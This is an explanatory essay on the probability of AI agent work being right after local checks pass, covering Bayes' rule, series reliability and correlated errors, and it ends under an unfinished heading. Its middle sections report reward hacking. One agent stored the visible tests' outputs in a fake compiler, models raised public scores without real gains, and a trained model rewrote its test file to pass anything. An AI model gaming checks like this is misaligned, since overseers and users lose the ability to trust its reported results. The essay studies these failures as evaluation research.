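# Why many passed local checks overstate confidence in an agent's overall result

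## The inference from passed checks to a right result

People tend to judge long, multi-step work by the checks it passed along the way. For example, a manager who will never read thousands of lines of code can still see which checks passed. This habit matters more now that AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision. Passed checks on the parts often justify less confidence in the whole result than they seem to. The reasons come from probability theory, the reliability engineering of machines with many parts, and software testing.

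In an invented case, a small wholesale company asks an AI agent to build a database program for its customers and orders. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that receives a goal and then calls tools, such as a file editor or a test runner, in a control loop until it decides that it has finished. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools, whereas a simpler system follows a path that a programmer set in advance.

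This agent splits the job into 40 steps. One step produces the code that stores a row. Three others produce the code for operations in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. SELECT picks out rows, JOIN matches rows in one table with rows in another, such as orders with their customers, and GROUP BY sorts rows into groups so that the program can total each one. The agent runs a test after each step and moves on only when the test passes. At the end it reports that all 40 tests passed, and the company's owner concludes that the program is almost certainly right.

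The set-up is realistic. Anthropic has described a coding system in which one agent builds an application one feature at a time, and a second agent grades each chunk against criteria the two agreed on before any code was written. The database is based on a task in *SpecBench*, by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in which the tests the agent can see exercise SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them in single queries.

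A step is any part of the agent's task that produces something a person could judge right or wrong. A local check tests or reviews one step or one feature rather than the finished result, so all 40 tests are local checks. Testers would call them component tests. ISTQB, an international body that certifies testers, has separate entries in its *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* for integration testing, which looks for defects where components meet, and acceptance testing, which checks the system against its users' needs. The owner's report includes no tests of either kind.

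A false pass occurs when a check approves something that is wrong. ISTQB uses the term "false-pass result", with the synonym "false negative", which is confusing for anyone who thinks of a pass as the positive outcome.

The overall claim is the statement about the finished result that someone wants to rely on. For the owner, it is that the program correctly answers every query its specification allows. This claim is about the program, not the agent's report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Confidence in a claim is the probability that it is true given the evidence, and doubt is one minus that probability, as in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

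### Conditional probability and independence

If you roll a die under a cup, the probability of a six is 1/6. If a friend then peeks and truthfully tells you the number is even, three possibilities remain, one of them a six, so the probability rises to 1/3. This is a conditional probability, written P(six | even), where the bar means "given". The order matters, because P(even | six) is 1, since every six is even.

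Readers of a test report can easily confuse P(pass | right), the probability that correct code passes, with P(right | pass), the probability that passing code is correct. P(pass | right) is close to 1 because a decent test nearly always passes correct code. The owner needs P(right | pass), and calculating it with Bayes' rule also requires the probability, before the test, that the code was correct and the probability that the test passes wrong code.

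Two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. If you roll two dice, a six on the first leaves the chance of a six on the second at 1/6. Rolling a six and rolling an even number on a single die are not independent, because learning that the roll was even doubles the chance that it was a six, from 1/6 to 1/3.

The steps of a program are seldom independent. If the agent misread the company's date format in step 3, then steps 17 and 30, which also handle dates, are more likely to be wrong too, and tests the agent wrote under the same misreading are more likely to miss the errors. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 dependent observations can carry far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Forty passed checks can likewise provide far less evidence than forty independent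 ones would.

### Three figures that sound alike

The owner's "almost certainly right" blurs three numbers.

The share of checks passed, here 40 out of 40, or 100%, is a count of test results, not the probability of anything about the program. It can even understate the program's quality. If two of the tests had contained a wrong expected answer, a flawless program would have scored 38 out of 40. The count also gives every feature the same weight, one test each, however often people use it. Zhao draws a related distinction between tests meant to expose faults and tests meant to estimate how often failures will occur in use. A suite that is good at exposing faults doesn't necessarily provide that estimate.

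Another measure is the probability that a random use of the result goes well, which depends on the user as much as on the program. Reliability engineers describe use with an operational profile, which in the simplest case lists the demands people make on a system and the probability of each. Two people running identical software can have different chances of meeting a failure because one often makes the request that triggers the fault and the other rarely does.

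The last is the probability that the whole result is right, with no fault anywhere. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, connect it to the chance of failure in use. Software without faults never fails, so all the risk comes from the case in which a fault exists:

P(a random use fails) = P(it fails | the program is faulty) × P(the program is faulty)

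An invented example shows how much the three figures can differ. In this example, the only possible fault is that the program gives wrong totals when it groups by a column that a JOIN brought in, as in a query for sales by customer region. An expert who has weighed all the evidence gives this fault a probability of 40%, so confidence that the whole program is right is 60%. An analyst asks for such totals in a quarter of her queries, and if the fault exists, all of those queries return wrong totals. Her next query therefore has a 0.25 × 0.40 = 10% chance of failing and a 90% chance of succeeding. The three figures for the same program at the same time are 100%, 90% and 60%.

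A clerk in the same office mostly looks up addresses and needs a total by region once in 200 queries. For the clerk the next query goes well with probability 99.8%. Rushby and colleagues also give the formula for a run of *n* uses without failure. If *p* is the probability that the program has no fault, and *q* the probability that a single use fails when it has one, then

P(*n* uses all go well) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

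provided that the uses are independent draws from the same profile. With the invented numbers this gives:

| | Analyst | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks passed | 100% | 100% |
| Next query goes well | 90% | 99.8% |
| Next 20 queries all go well | 60% | 96% |
| Whole program is right | 60% | 60% |

As the number of uses grows, the second term of the formula shrinks and *p* stays the same. The total falls almost to *p* after 20 queries for the analyst and after about a thousand for the clerk. So someone who will use a program heavily for years and cannot tolerate a single wrong answer should care about the probability that the whole program is right, even though any one query looks safe. Rushby and colleagues argue that this lower bound explains why certification of aircraft software works by building confidence that the software has no serious faults, from which a low chance of failure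 follows.

A fault hardly matters for other purposes. Zhao calculates that a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years add up to 0.02 failures a year, whereas a single fault that causes one every five years contributes 0.2. By that standard, the clerk is right to be relaxed. But the owner's claim covered every query the specification allows, so the relevant number is 60%, and the report of 40 passes contains no estimate of it.

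### The five premises

To get from 40 passes to the overall claim, the owner has to accept something like this, probably without spelling it out:

1. A pass makes its step very probably right.
2. Near-certainty about each step gives near-certainty about all of them.
3. What one check misses, another will catch.
4. The checks examine everything that matters.
5. Right parts make a right whole.

Therefore the program is very probably right.

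None of these is foolish. Each is true in some circumstances, and the task is to find out which.

A test of a step that turns a month's number into its name can check all twelve inputs against a correct list, so a pass shows that the step is correct. The test for JOIN may cover much less of the possible input, such as two three-row tables in which every order has a customer. Code that mishandles orders without a customer would still pass that test. Both passes appear as a tick in the report, but the month test justifies more confidence than the JOIN test.

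If we are certain of each step, we can be certain of all of them together. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) points out that any number of certain statements can be combined without losing confidence, while combining uncertain ones generally lowers it. This difficulty is known as the paradox of the preface, which *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) sets beside the lottery paradox. An author who has taken care over every statement in a book believes each one, yet accepts responsibility in the preface for the mistakes that remain. Both attitudes are reasonable because small doubts accumulate over many statements. They also accumulate over a program of 40 steps. If the steps are independent, the combined confidence is the product of the separate ones. The loss can be smaller when steps tend to be right or wrong together.

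Other passed tests make up for one weak test only if some of them check the same thing. A test of sorting doesn't check the code for storing dates, although a later test that happens to run on top of earlier code may expose an old error by luck. Even two checks of the same step may miss the same error. An agent that took "net sales" to include refunds will write code that includes them and a test that expects them. Comparing the output with figures from the company's accountant could reveal the mistake, since the accountant did not learn the meaning of "net sales" from the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the central difficulty in checking agents' work as the fact that the checker often has the same information as the worker. It recommends that a report state what was checked, and where, separately from how confident anyone is.

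Errors can also pass because no test exists for them. Afoud and Wu observe that an automatic check passes any error its condition does not express. A check can cover everything a narrow job requires. For example, a routine that sorts numbers is correct if its output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. The wholesale company's needs are harder to cover completely. The program might lose an order when two people save at the same moment, or the owner might have wanted prices without tax but the specification omitted this. The discussion in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) likewise notes that, in mathematical reasoning by language models, local checks cannot establish whether a solution addresses the intended problem or starts from valid premises.

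Finally, suppose that every step is correct and that each check covers everything that matters about its own step. That would be enough if the job were to translate 40 unrelated product labels, but the parts of a program or an argument also have to fit together. *VeryTrace* (2026) notes that sound steps in a chain of reasoning do not guarantee that the final conclusion follows from them. In the company's database, the JOIN code may return a column named "customers.region" while the GROUP BY code looks for "region". The query for sales by region then fails, even though each piece passes its own test.

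## What a single passed check shows

The owner's first premise was that a step that passes its check is very probably correct. That depends on how often steps like it are correct before testing, how often the test passes correct work, and how often it passes incorrect work. The report of 40 passes doesn't include any of these rates.

The figures in this example are invented. The agent gets 95% of steps like the JOIN step right. The test passes 98% of right steps (the other 2% fail for reasons such as a timeout) and 20% of wrong ones, so its detection rate is 80%. Out of 10,000 such steps, 9,500 are right, and 9,310 of those pass. The other 500 are wrong, and 100 of those pass. So 9,310 of the 9,410 steps that pass are right, or 98.9%.

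Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols. If *p* is the share of steps that are right beforehand, *t* the share of right steps that pass, and *f* the false-pass rate, then

P(right | pass) = *p* *t* / (*p* *t* + (1 − *p*) *f*)

The top of the fraction counts the right steps that pass, and the bottom counts everything that passes.

The premise holds for this step, but largely because the agent was already reliable. Without running the test, someone could have been 95% confident that the step was right. The test cut the chance of an error from 5% to 1.1%, which is useful but less than one might expect from a pass. Failures are less reliable evidence than passes here. Of the 10,000 steps, 590 fail the test, but 190 of those are right, so nearly a third of the failures are false alarms.

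### How strong a pass is

Odds separate the test's contribution from the agent's record. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 95% is 19 to 1. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the rule in this form:

odds after a pass = odds before × *t* / *f*

The multiplier *t* / *f* is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often correct work passes than incorrect work. Here it is 0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9, so the odds rise from 19 to 1 to about 93 to 1, which is again a probability of 98.9%.

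Almost all the possible improvement in the test would come from reducing false passes. If the test never failed correct code, *t* would rise from 98% to 100%, but the likelihood ratio would rise only from 4.9 to 5. Halving the false-pass rate from 20% to 10% would double the ratio to 9.8.

A check that could hardly have failed has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose the JOIN test only confirms that the query finishes without crashing, which 98% of right versions and 90% of wrong ones do. The ratio is then 1.09, and a pass raises confidence that the query is right from 95% to 95.4%. If the ratio were exactly 1, a pass would not change confidence. By contrast, wrong code cannot pass the test of the month names, so a pass shows that the code is right, however poor the agent's record.

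The ratio can also drop below 1. The agent's "net sales" test fails correct code and passes wrong code, so a pass is evidence of an error.

The table gives the confidence after a pass for several invented agents and tests, with *t* at 98% throughout.

| Right beforehand | 1% of wrong steps pass | 20% pass | 50% pass | 98% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 97.4% | 95% |
| 50% | 99% | 83% | 66% | 50% |
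| 20% | 96% | 55% | 33% | 20% |

If an agent is right 95% of the time, a worthless test still leaves the owner 95% confident in the result, so a weak test can go unnoticed for a long time. The test matters far more when the agent is right only 20% of the time, because nearly all of the owner's confidence in a passed result then depends on it.

Measuring *t* and *f* requires a collection of work whose correctness is already known. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) assembled one in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* from recordings of an agent carrying out tasks on websites, such as finding and buying a product. Human annotators decided whether each of 140 runs had succeeded, and the researchers compared three automatic judges with their labels. These judges assess a whole task rather than one step, but the arithmetic is the same. The last two columns below are calculated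 from the measured rates, and the last also assumes that half of the runs being judged are correct.

| Judge | Right runs passed | Wrong runs passed | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 76% | 45% | 1.7 | 63% |
| WebJudge | 67% | 22% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Universal Verifier | 68% | 1% | about 68 | 99% |

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built, rejects about a third of good work. Its passes are still much stronger evidence than WebVoyager's, because it passes almost no bad work. Its likelihood ratio of 68 is fragile, since a false-pass rate of 1% in 140 runs amounts to about one run. On another 106 runs, with outside annotators, the false-pass rate was 8% and the ratio fell to 8.6. A likelihood ratio measured on one kind of work may not hold for another.

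A judge that scores lower on accuracy, the usual measure, can still be the better choice for someone who only reads its passes. When Rosset and colleagues replaced the language model inside WebJudge with a newer one, its accuracy, measured as agreement with the human labels, fell from 72% to 64%. But the new version rejected many more successes and failures alike, so its false-pass rate fell from 22% to 7%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass doubled to about 6.

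### Ten agents that checked their own work

The 95% starting rate in the running example is generous. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured all three quantities for ten terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a command line. Each agent used a different language model and attempted the 89 tasks in the TerminalBench2.1 benchmark three times. After writing a solution, an agent typically ran it, compiled it or inspected the files it had produced.

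Agents keep editing after they check their work, so one cannot tell from the final grade whether the work was right when it passed the check. The researchers therefore had three language models read the record of every run and mark the first action after which the agent had a complete solution it could have submitted, right or wrong. The same models noted whether the agent's first round of checks on that solution found an error, found no error or gave no usable result. The models did not see the official grades, and a majority vote settled most disagreements. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands through the marked action in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the benchmark's official grader on the result. This produced a valid grade in 2,498 of 2,549 replays.

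In one run, for example, the task was to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in the proof language Coq. The agent wrote a full proof, and the mark goes there. The official grader rejected the replayed version. The agent's own next move was to compile the proof, the compiler reported an error, and the run counts as one in which the check exposed a wrong solution. (The agent then repaired it.)

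The three models' marking was between 77% and 87% accurate on 20 runs that people had checked by hand. The replays and the official grader supply the data on what was right or wrong, so the main risk is that a model put the mark in the wrong place or misread what a check had shown.

Nearly every agent checked its work nearly every time. Averaged over the ten:

- The checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong solutions.
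- 90.25% of the right solutions passed.
- When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time.
- When a check reported no error, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time.

It seems odd that the same checks could be so reliable about errors and so unreliable about passes. The explanation is that only 31.93% of the solutions were right before the checks began. If 61.43% of wrong solutions produced an error signal, about 38.57% did not, and the formula gives

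P(right | pass) = (0.3193 × 0.9025) / (0.3193 × 0.9025 + 0.6807 × 0.3857) = 52.3%

The same inputs give a reliability of 93.1% for an error signal. Both results are close to the reported ones. Most of the remaining difference arises because Luo and colleagues calculated each figure separately for each model and then averaged the results, which gives a different answer from applying the formula to averaged inputs. When the formula is applied to each of the ten models separately, its results are all within 0.8 percentage points of the reported values and average 51.1%. This table shows four of the models.

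| Model | Right beforehand | Wrong ones caught | Right ones passed | Right given a pass, by the formula | Right given a pass, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 92.6% | 29.5% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 90.4% | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 91.5% | 63.8% | 64.2% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 89.8% | 67.4% | 67.3% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model here, was a better checker of its own work than GPT-5.5. It caught 70% of its wrong solutions where GPT-5.5 caught half, and the likelihood ratio of its passes was 3.1 against 1.8. Yet a pass from Qwen3.5-9B was right less than a third of the time, and a pass from GPT-5.5 nearly two thirds of the time, because the small model so rarely had a right solution to pass. (It may also be that a weak model's errors are easier to catch. A program that doesn't start will fail almost any test.)

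For the same reason, the 51.52% figure can't be applied to passed checks in general. The average likelihood ratio in the study is about 2.3. If the hypothetical agent that gets 95% of its steps right used checks of that strength, a step that passed would have a 97.8% chance of being right.

The figure is also not the agents' final success rate, because they kept working after the first checks. They repaired about half of the exposed errors and finished with 57.34% of tasks right on average. Many of the checks that passed also tested very little. The marking rules counted any successful check, so confirming that the output file existed was a pass, even if the agent never examined the contents.

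*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and found that a passed check was even weaker evidence of correct code. Ten agents extended a software feature through two to ten stages, each building on their own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, and the agents never learned the results. About three quarters of the stages ended with the agent's own test passing. Of these, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of stages when its own last test had passed and 68.1% when it had failed.

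The previous stage's result on the hidden tests predicted the next stage's result far better than the agent's own test did. After a stage that had passed the hidden tests, the next stage passed them 70.2% of the time, and 71.3% of the time if the agent's own test passed. After a failed stage, the figures were 22.6% and 24.5%. The agent's test added only a point or two, while the earlier result went with a difference of nearly 50 points. If the company's agent behaved like these, the owner would learn more about step 17 by finding out whether step 16 was correct than from step 17's own passed check.

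### Retrying until something passes

When a test fails, the agent normally tries again, and the owner sees only the final pass. Suppose each attempt at a hard step has a 20% chance of being right, and the agent uses the same invented test as before. The chance that an attempt is right and passes is 0.20 × 0.98 = 19.6%, and the chance that it is wrong and passes is 0.80 × 0.20 = 16%. The other 64.4% of attempts fail the test. A step that passes on the first attempt therefore has a 19.6 / 35.6, or 55%, chance of being right.

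Now suppose that after each failure the agent throws its work away and starts afresh, so that the attempts are independent. The second attempt has the same three probabilities as the first, and so does the seventh. Whenever the pass comes, it means 55%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If *s* is the chance that an attempt passes and *a* the chance that it is right and passes, then

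P(right work accepted within *n* attempts) = (*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ)

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt has passed by then, and it approaches 1 as attempts increase. The first factor stays at 55% in this example. After ten attempts, 98.8% of such steps would have passed the check, but only 54% of all steps would be right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reaches the same limit for unlimited attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) draws the practical consequence that if a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted attempts, the weak model cannot catch up by retrying.

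Retrying does hide which steps were hard. Suppose that 36 of the company's 40 steps are easy (each attempt has a 95% chance of being right) and four are hard (20%), and that the owner doesn't know which are which. With one attempt each, two or three of the hard steps would probably fail their checks. With retries, all 40 steps eventually pass. On average, about 2.2 of the 40 are then wrong, and the four hard steps account for 1.8 of those.

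The number of attempts each step took would help the owner find the hard steps. A step that passed on the first attempt is almost certainly easy, and the owner can be 97% confident in it. A step that failed twice before passing is probably hard, and the owner should be only about 62% confident in it, even though it passed the same test and got the same tick.

Difficulty is this uneven in practice. Iyengar reports that an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged a 27% success rate per attempt across 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 96% of the problems. They did so on only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

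Stroebl and colleagues generated 200 solutions per task on a set of short programming problems, accepted the first that passed the standard tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests on it. False passes, meaning accepted solutions that failed the larger set, became more common as the number of permitted attempts grew. This can happen even if each attempt is a fresh draw, because models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts and the late passes came from the hard ones. With a penalty for a false pass four times the reward for a correct solution, the best policy for the four models they plotted was to stop after five attempts or fewer, even if computing time was free.

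Rerunning the test on unchanged work does change what a pass means. Some tests are flaky, meaning they give different results on the same code. Suppose that the 20% false-pass rate is pure chance on each run and that the agent reruns a failed test up to twice. With three chances to pass, wrong work now passes with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. Right work already passed 98% of the time, so its pass rate can barely rise. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 4.9 to about 2. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a pipeline that retries in this way without recording the attempts accumulates work that passed by chance. It recommends logging every rerun as a separate check of the same version.

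### When the attempts adapt to the check

Agents rarely start over after a failure. They read the error message and change the code, which is usually good, since a message such as "expected 12 rows, got 9" can lead them to the actual fault. But it can also lead to a change that produces 12 rows only for this one test. The work is then still wrong but now passes, which raises the false-pass rate. On the hard step, if adaptation raised that rate from 20% to 60% without making any more of the work right, the chance that work which passes is right would be 29% instead of 55%.

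An extreme case comes from *SpecBench*, the benchmark with visible and hidden tests. One task was to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Zhao and colleagues found that the coding agent Codex had instead run the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognized each test program, looked up the output and produced code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

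The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent was working inside AIDE, a search program that keeps many versions and favors the one with the best visible score, so AIDE chose the table, which was a fake compiler. Between these two candidates, a passed visible test was evidence for the fake, because it passed those tests nearly twice as often as the genuine compiler. Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare in *SpecBench*, but even without them, any search that keeps whatever scores best will also keep errors that the tests miss.

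In an appendix to *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues report an earlier study that followed this process over time. Three models, Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude-Opus-4.5, each spent 100 steps improving a piece of code with access to only a public score. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the code was a kernel, a small routine that runs on a graphics processor. The public score was the kernel's speed when run alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model with the kernel built in. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, on problems such as scheduling and packing, the public score used a few test cases and the private score used the full set.

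In 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs, the public score improved and the private one did not. On KernelBench, the gap between the public and real success rates grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The researchers suggest that the early steps produce most of the real improvements, and that later steps increasingly raise only the public score.

They call all of these cases reward hacking, which may be too harsh for some of them. A kernel can be genuinely faster and still make no measurable difference to a whole training run. But either way, anyone who wanted faster training and read the public score as a pass got a false pass.

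The study also tested an obvious remedy, which was to have the agent review its changes after every improvement in the public score and ask whether it had been exploiting the score. With this review, the share of KernelBench runs with only a public gain fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On ALE-Bench, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%, though that result is less certain because it comes from only ten tasks.

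Models can also adapt to a check during training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test. The researchers first collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. At that stage, only about 1.2% of the passes were false.

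They then trained other models on these solutions, followed by further training that rewarded passing the test. In the final evaluation, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, passed without solving the puzzle 96.3% of the time, nearly always by rewriting the test to accept anything. The original test had not changed, but a pass now almost certainly meant that the answer was wrong, whereas earlier it had been strong evidence that the answer was right.

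Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, though it was trained on the same solutions with the same reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also hardly ever cheated when Khalifa and colleagues removed the false passes from the first round of training. They recommend that developers keep the test in a file that the model can read but not change.

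## Many steps that must all be right

The owner can be nearly certain that each step is right without being nearly certain that all of them are, contrary to the owner's second premise. Suppose the agent found none of the 40 steps hard, so each passed step has the running example's 98.9% chance of being right. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is about 65%.

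Reliability engineers would call the program a series system, which TU Berlin's *System Reliability* defines as a system that works if and only if all its components work. An old string of Christmas lights is one, since a single dead bulb breaks the circuit and darkens the rest. For the owner, one wrong step is enough to make the overall claim false. (Whether 40 right steps are enough to make it true is a matter for the fifth premise.)

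The calculation starts from two steps. The chance that both are right is the chance that step 1 is right, multiplied by the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 is. Each further step adds a factor:

P(all *n* right) = P(1 right) × P(2 right | 1 right) × … × P(*n* right | all earlier steps right)

As Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out, this equation is exact however the steps depend on one another. If the steps are independent, the conditions drop out and leave the product rule:

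P(all *n* right) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

For the 40 steps, this is 0.9894⁴⁰, or 65%.

### Lusser's law

Engineers also call the product rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on German missiles in the Second World War. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) recounts that the first ten V-1 flying bombs all exploded on the launch pad or fell short into the English Channel, even though their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Lusser's explanation was that a missile with many parts can be unreliable even if every part is good, because the reliabilities multiply.

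The details of the story vary. Høyland and Rausand describe Lusser as a mathematician who advised Wernher von Braun's group, but Lusser was an aircraft designer at Fieseler, the company that developed the V-1, and von Braun's group built the V-2. Monash University's *Reliability PHA*, a set of lecture slides, places the discovery in the testing of the V-2. The slides also mention the idea that the law replaced, a "weak link" model in which a chain is as reliable as its worst part. That model would give the company's program a reliability of 98.9%. Under the product rule, a chain of imperfect parts is always less reliable than its weakest part, and the difference grows with its length:

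| Confidence in each step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 98.9% | 90% | 65% | 34% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |

The table also shows how much a small improvement in each step can achieve. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about language models. If steps are independent and errors are not repaired, a model with per-step accuracy *p* has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(*p*) steps without error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which might look negligible on a test of single steps, lets the model complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

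To be 95% confident that all 40 steps are right, the owner would need to be 99.87% confident in each one. The agent in the example gets 95% of its steps right before testing, so its tests could pass only about 2.4% of wrong steps, instead of 20%.

A few weak steps can lower the chance of a correct overall result more than many reliable steps do. If four of the 40 steps were hard, and each had a 55% chance of being right after a pass, the chance that all four were right would be 9%. The other 36 have a 68% chance of all being right, so the chance that all 40 are right is about 6%. The owner would receive the same report of 40 passes whether or not some of the steps were hard.

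### Limits that hold without independence

Forty steps by one agent working from one specification are unlikely to be independent. Lin and colleagues show how much dependence can matter, using two steps whose success is decided by the same coin toss. Each step is right half the time, so the product rule gives a 25% chance that both are right. The true chance is 50% if both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

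For the company's program, the possible range is narrower. Suppose 9,410 companies each receive a program whose 40 steps all passed their checks, and each step is wrong in 100 of the programs. (These are the invented rates from before, since 9,310 out of 9,410 is 98.9%.) The number of programs with no wrong steps depends on how the errors are spread among the programs.

In the worst case, no program has more than one wrong step, so the errors affect 40 × 100 = 4,000 programs and leave 5,410, or 57%, fully right. In the best case, the same 100 programs contain all the errors, and the other 9,310, or 98.9%, are fully right. If the errors are independent, about 6,140 programs are fully right, which is the 65% from the product rule.

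These limits are the Fréchet bounds, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If *d* = 1 − *p* is the doubt about a step, then

1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) ≤ P(all right) ≤ the smallest *p*

with zero as the lower limit if the doubts add up to more than one. The upper bound holds because all the steps cannot be right more often than the least reliable one is. The lower bound is one minus the sum of the doubts because errors spoil the most programs when they never overlap. If a program has two wrong steps, the sum counts it twice, so the true number of spoiled programs is smaller than the sum.

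*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes this sum of doubts as a cautious way to combine confidence in claims that may be correlated, but it can be too cautious to help. With the four hard steps, the doubts add up to about 2.2, so the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 55%.

When the doubts are small, though, adding them up requires barely more confidence in each step than assuming independence does. To reach 95% for 40 steps, the product rule requires 99.872% confidence in each step, and the sum of doubts requires 99.875%. An owner with 99.875% confidence in each step can guarantee the 95% without knowing how the errors are related.

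### When errors occur together

Errors in different steps often occur together, because one misunderstanding can spoil several steps. For a given chance of each step being right, this makes it more likely that all the steps are right than if the errors were independent.

An invented example shows why. The agent misunderstands the specification in one program out of ten, and each step in that program then has a 10% chance of being wrong. In the other nine, each step has a 0.07% chance of being wrong. Averaged over all ten programs, a step has a 98.9% chance of being right. The chance that all 40 steps are right is 88%, compared with 65% if errors were independent. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but here most of them are in the few programs that the agent misunderstood, which contain about four each.

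James Esary, Frank Proschan and David Walkup proved the general result in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). Their condition, called association, concerns scores that never fall when a wrong step becomes right, such as the number of right steps among the first ten, or whether step 40 is right. The steps are associated if no two such scores have a negative covariance, meaning that a high value of one never tends to go with a low value of the other.

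The result for series systems follows quickly. Let one score be 1 if all steps before step *k* are right and 0 otherwise, and let the other be 1 if step *k* is right and 0 otherwise. Since their covariance is not negative,

P(first *k* steps right) ≥ P(first *k* − 1 steps right) × *p*ₖ

Applying this to each step in turn shows that the chance of all steps being right is at least the product of their individual chances. So for associated steps, that chance is at least 65%, and the 57% bound is lower than it needs to be.

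Even if every pair of steps is positively correlated, all the steps may be right together less often than independence would predict. Suppose three steps are all wrong in 40% of programs, and exactly one is wrong in the other 60%, each equally often. Each step is then right 40% of the time, and any two are both right 20% of the time, more than the 16% that independence would give. But all three are never right together, while independence would give 6.4%. Errors can also be negatively correlated, for instance if an agent with limited time takes extra care over one step and rushes the next.

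Even technical works get the direction wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes ways to measure the reliability of agents, argues that positively correlated errors make success on a long task less likely than the product rule predicts. The argument already fails for two steps, where, as Lin and colleagues note, the exact formula is

P(both right) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

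A positive correlation ρ between steps raises the chance that all of them are right above the product of their separate chances. *Beyond pass@1* correctly says that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run. But if the average number of errors stays the same, greater variation can mean more runs with no errors as well as more runs with many. TU Berlin warns that correlated failures make its reliability formulas too optimistic, but for a series system, in which every step must succeed, they make the formula too pessimistic.

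The warning does apply to redundant parts, where the system works if any one of them does. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page in an engineering software manual, compares redundant and series systems. If two parts of reliability *R* always fail together, either system has reliability *R*. Assuming independence would understate the reliability of the series system, for which the product rule gives *R*², and overstate that of the redundant pair, for which the formula is 2*R* − *R*².

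Every step must be right for the result to be right, but only one check of a step needs to catch an error. Two checks that each catch 80% of errors will jointly catch 96% if their misses are independent, but only 80% if they miss the same errors. The owner therefore has more reason for confidence than the product rule suggests when step errors occur together, and less reason when check misses occur together. The misread specification could cause both, by putting most of the errors into a few programs and making the tests pass those errors. In that case, the 98.9% for each step would be too high.

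### Do an agent's errors occur together?

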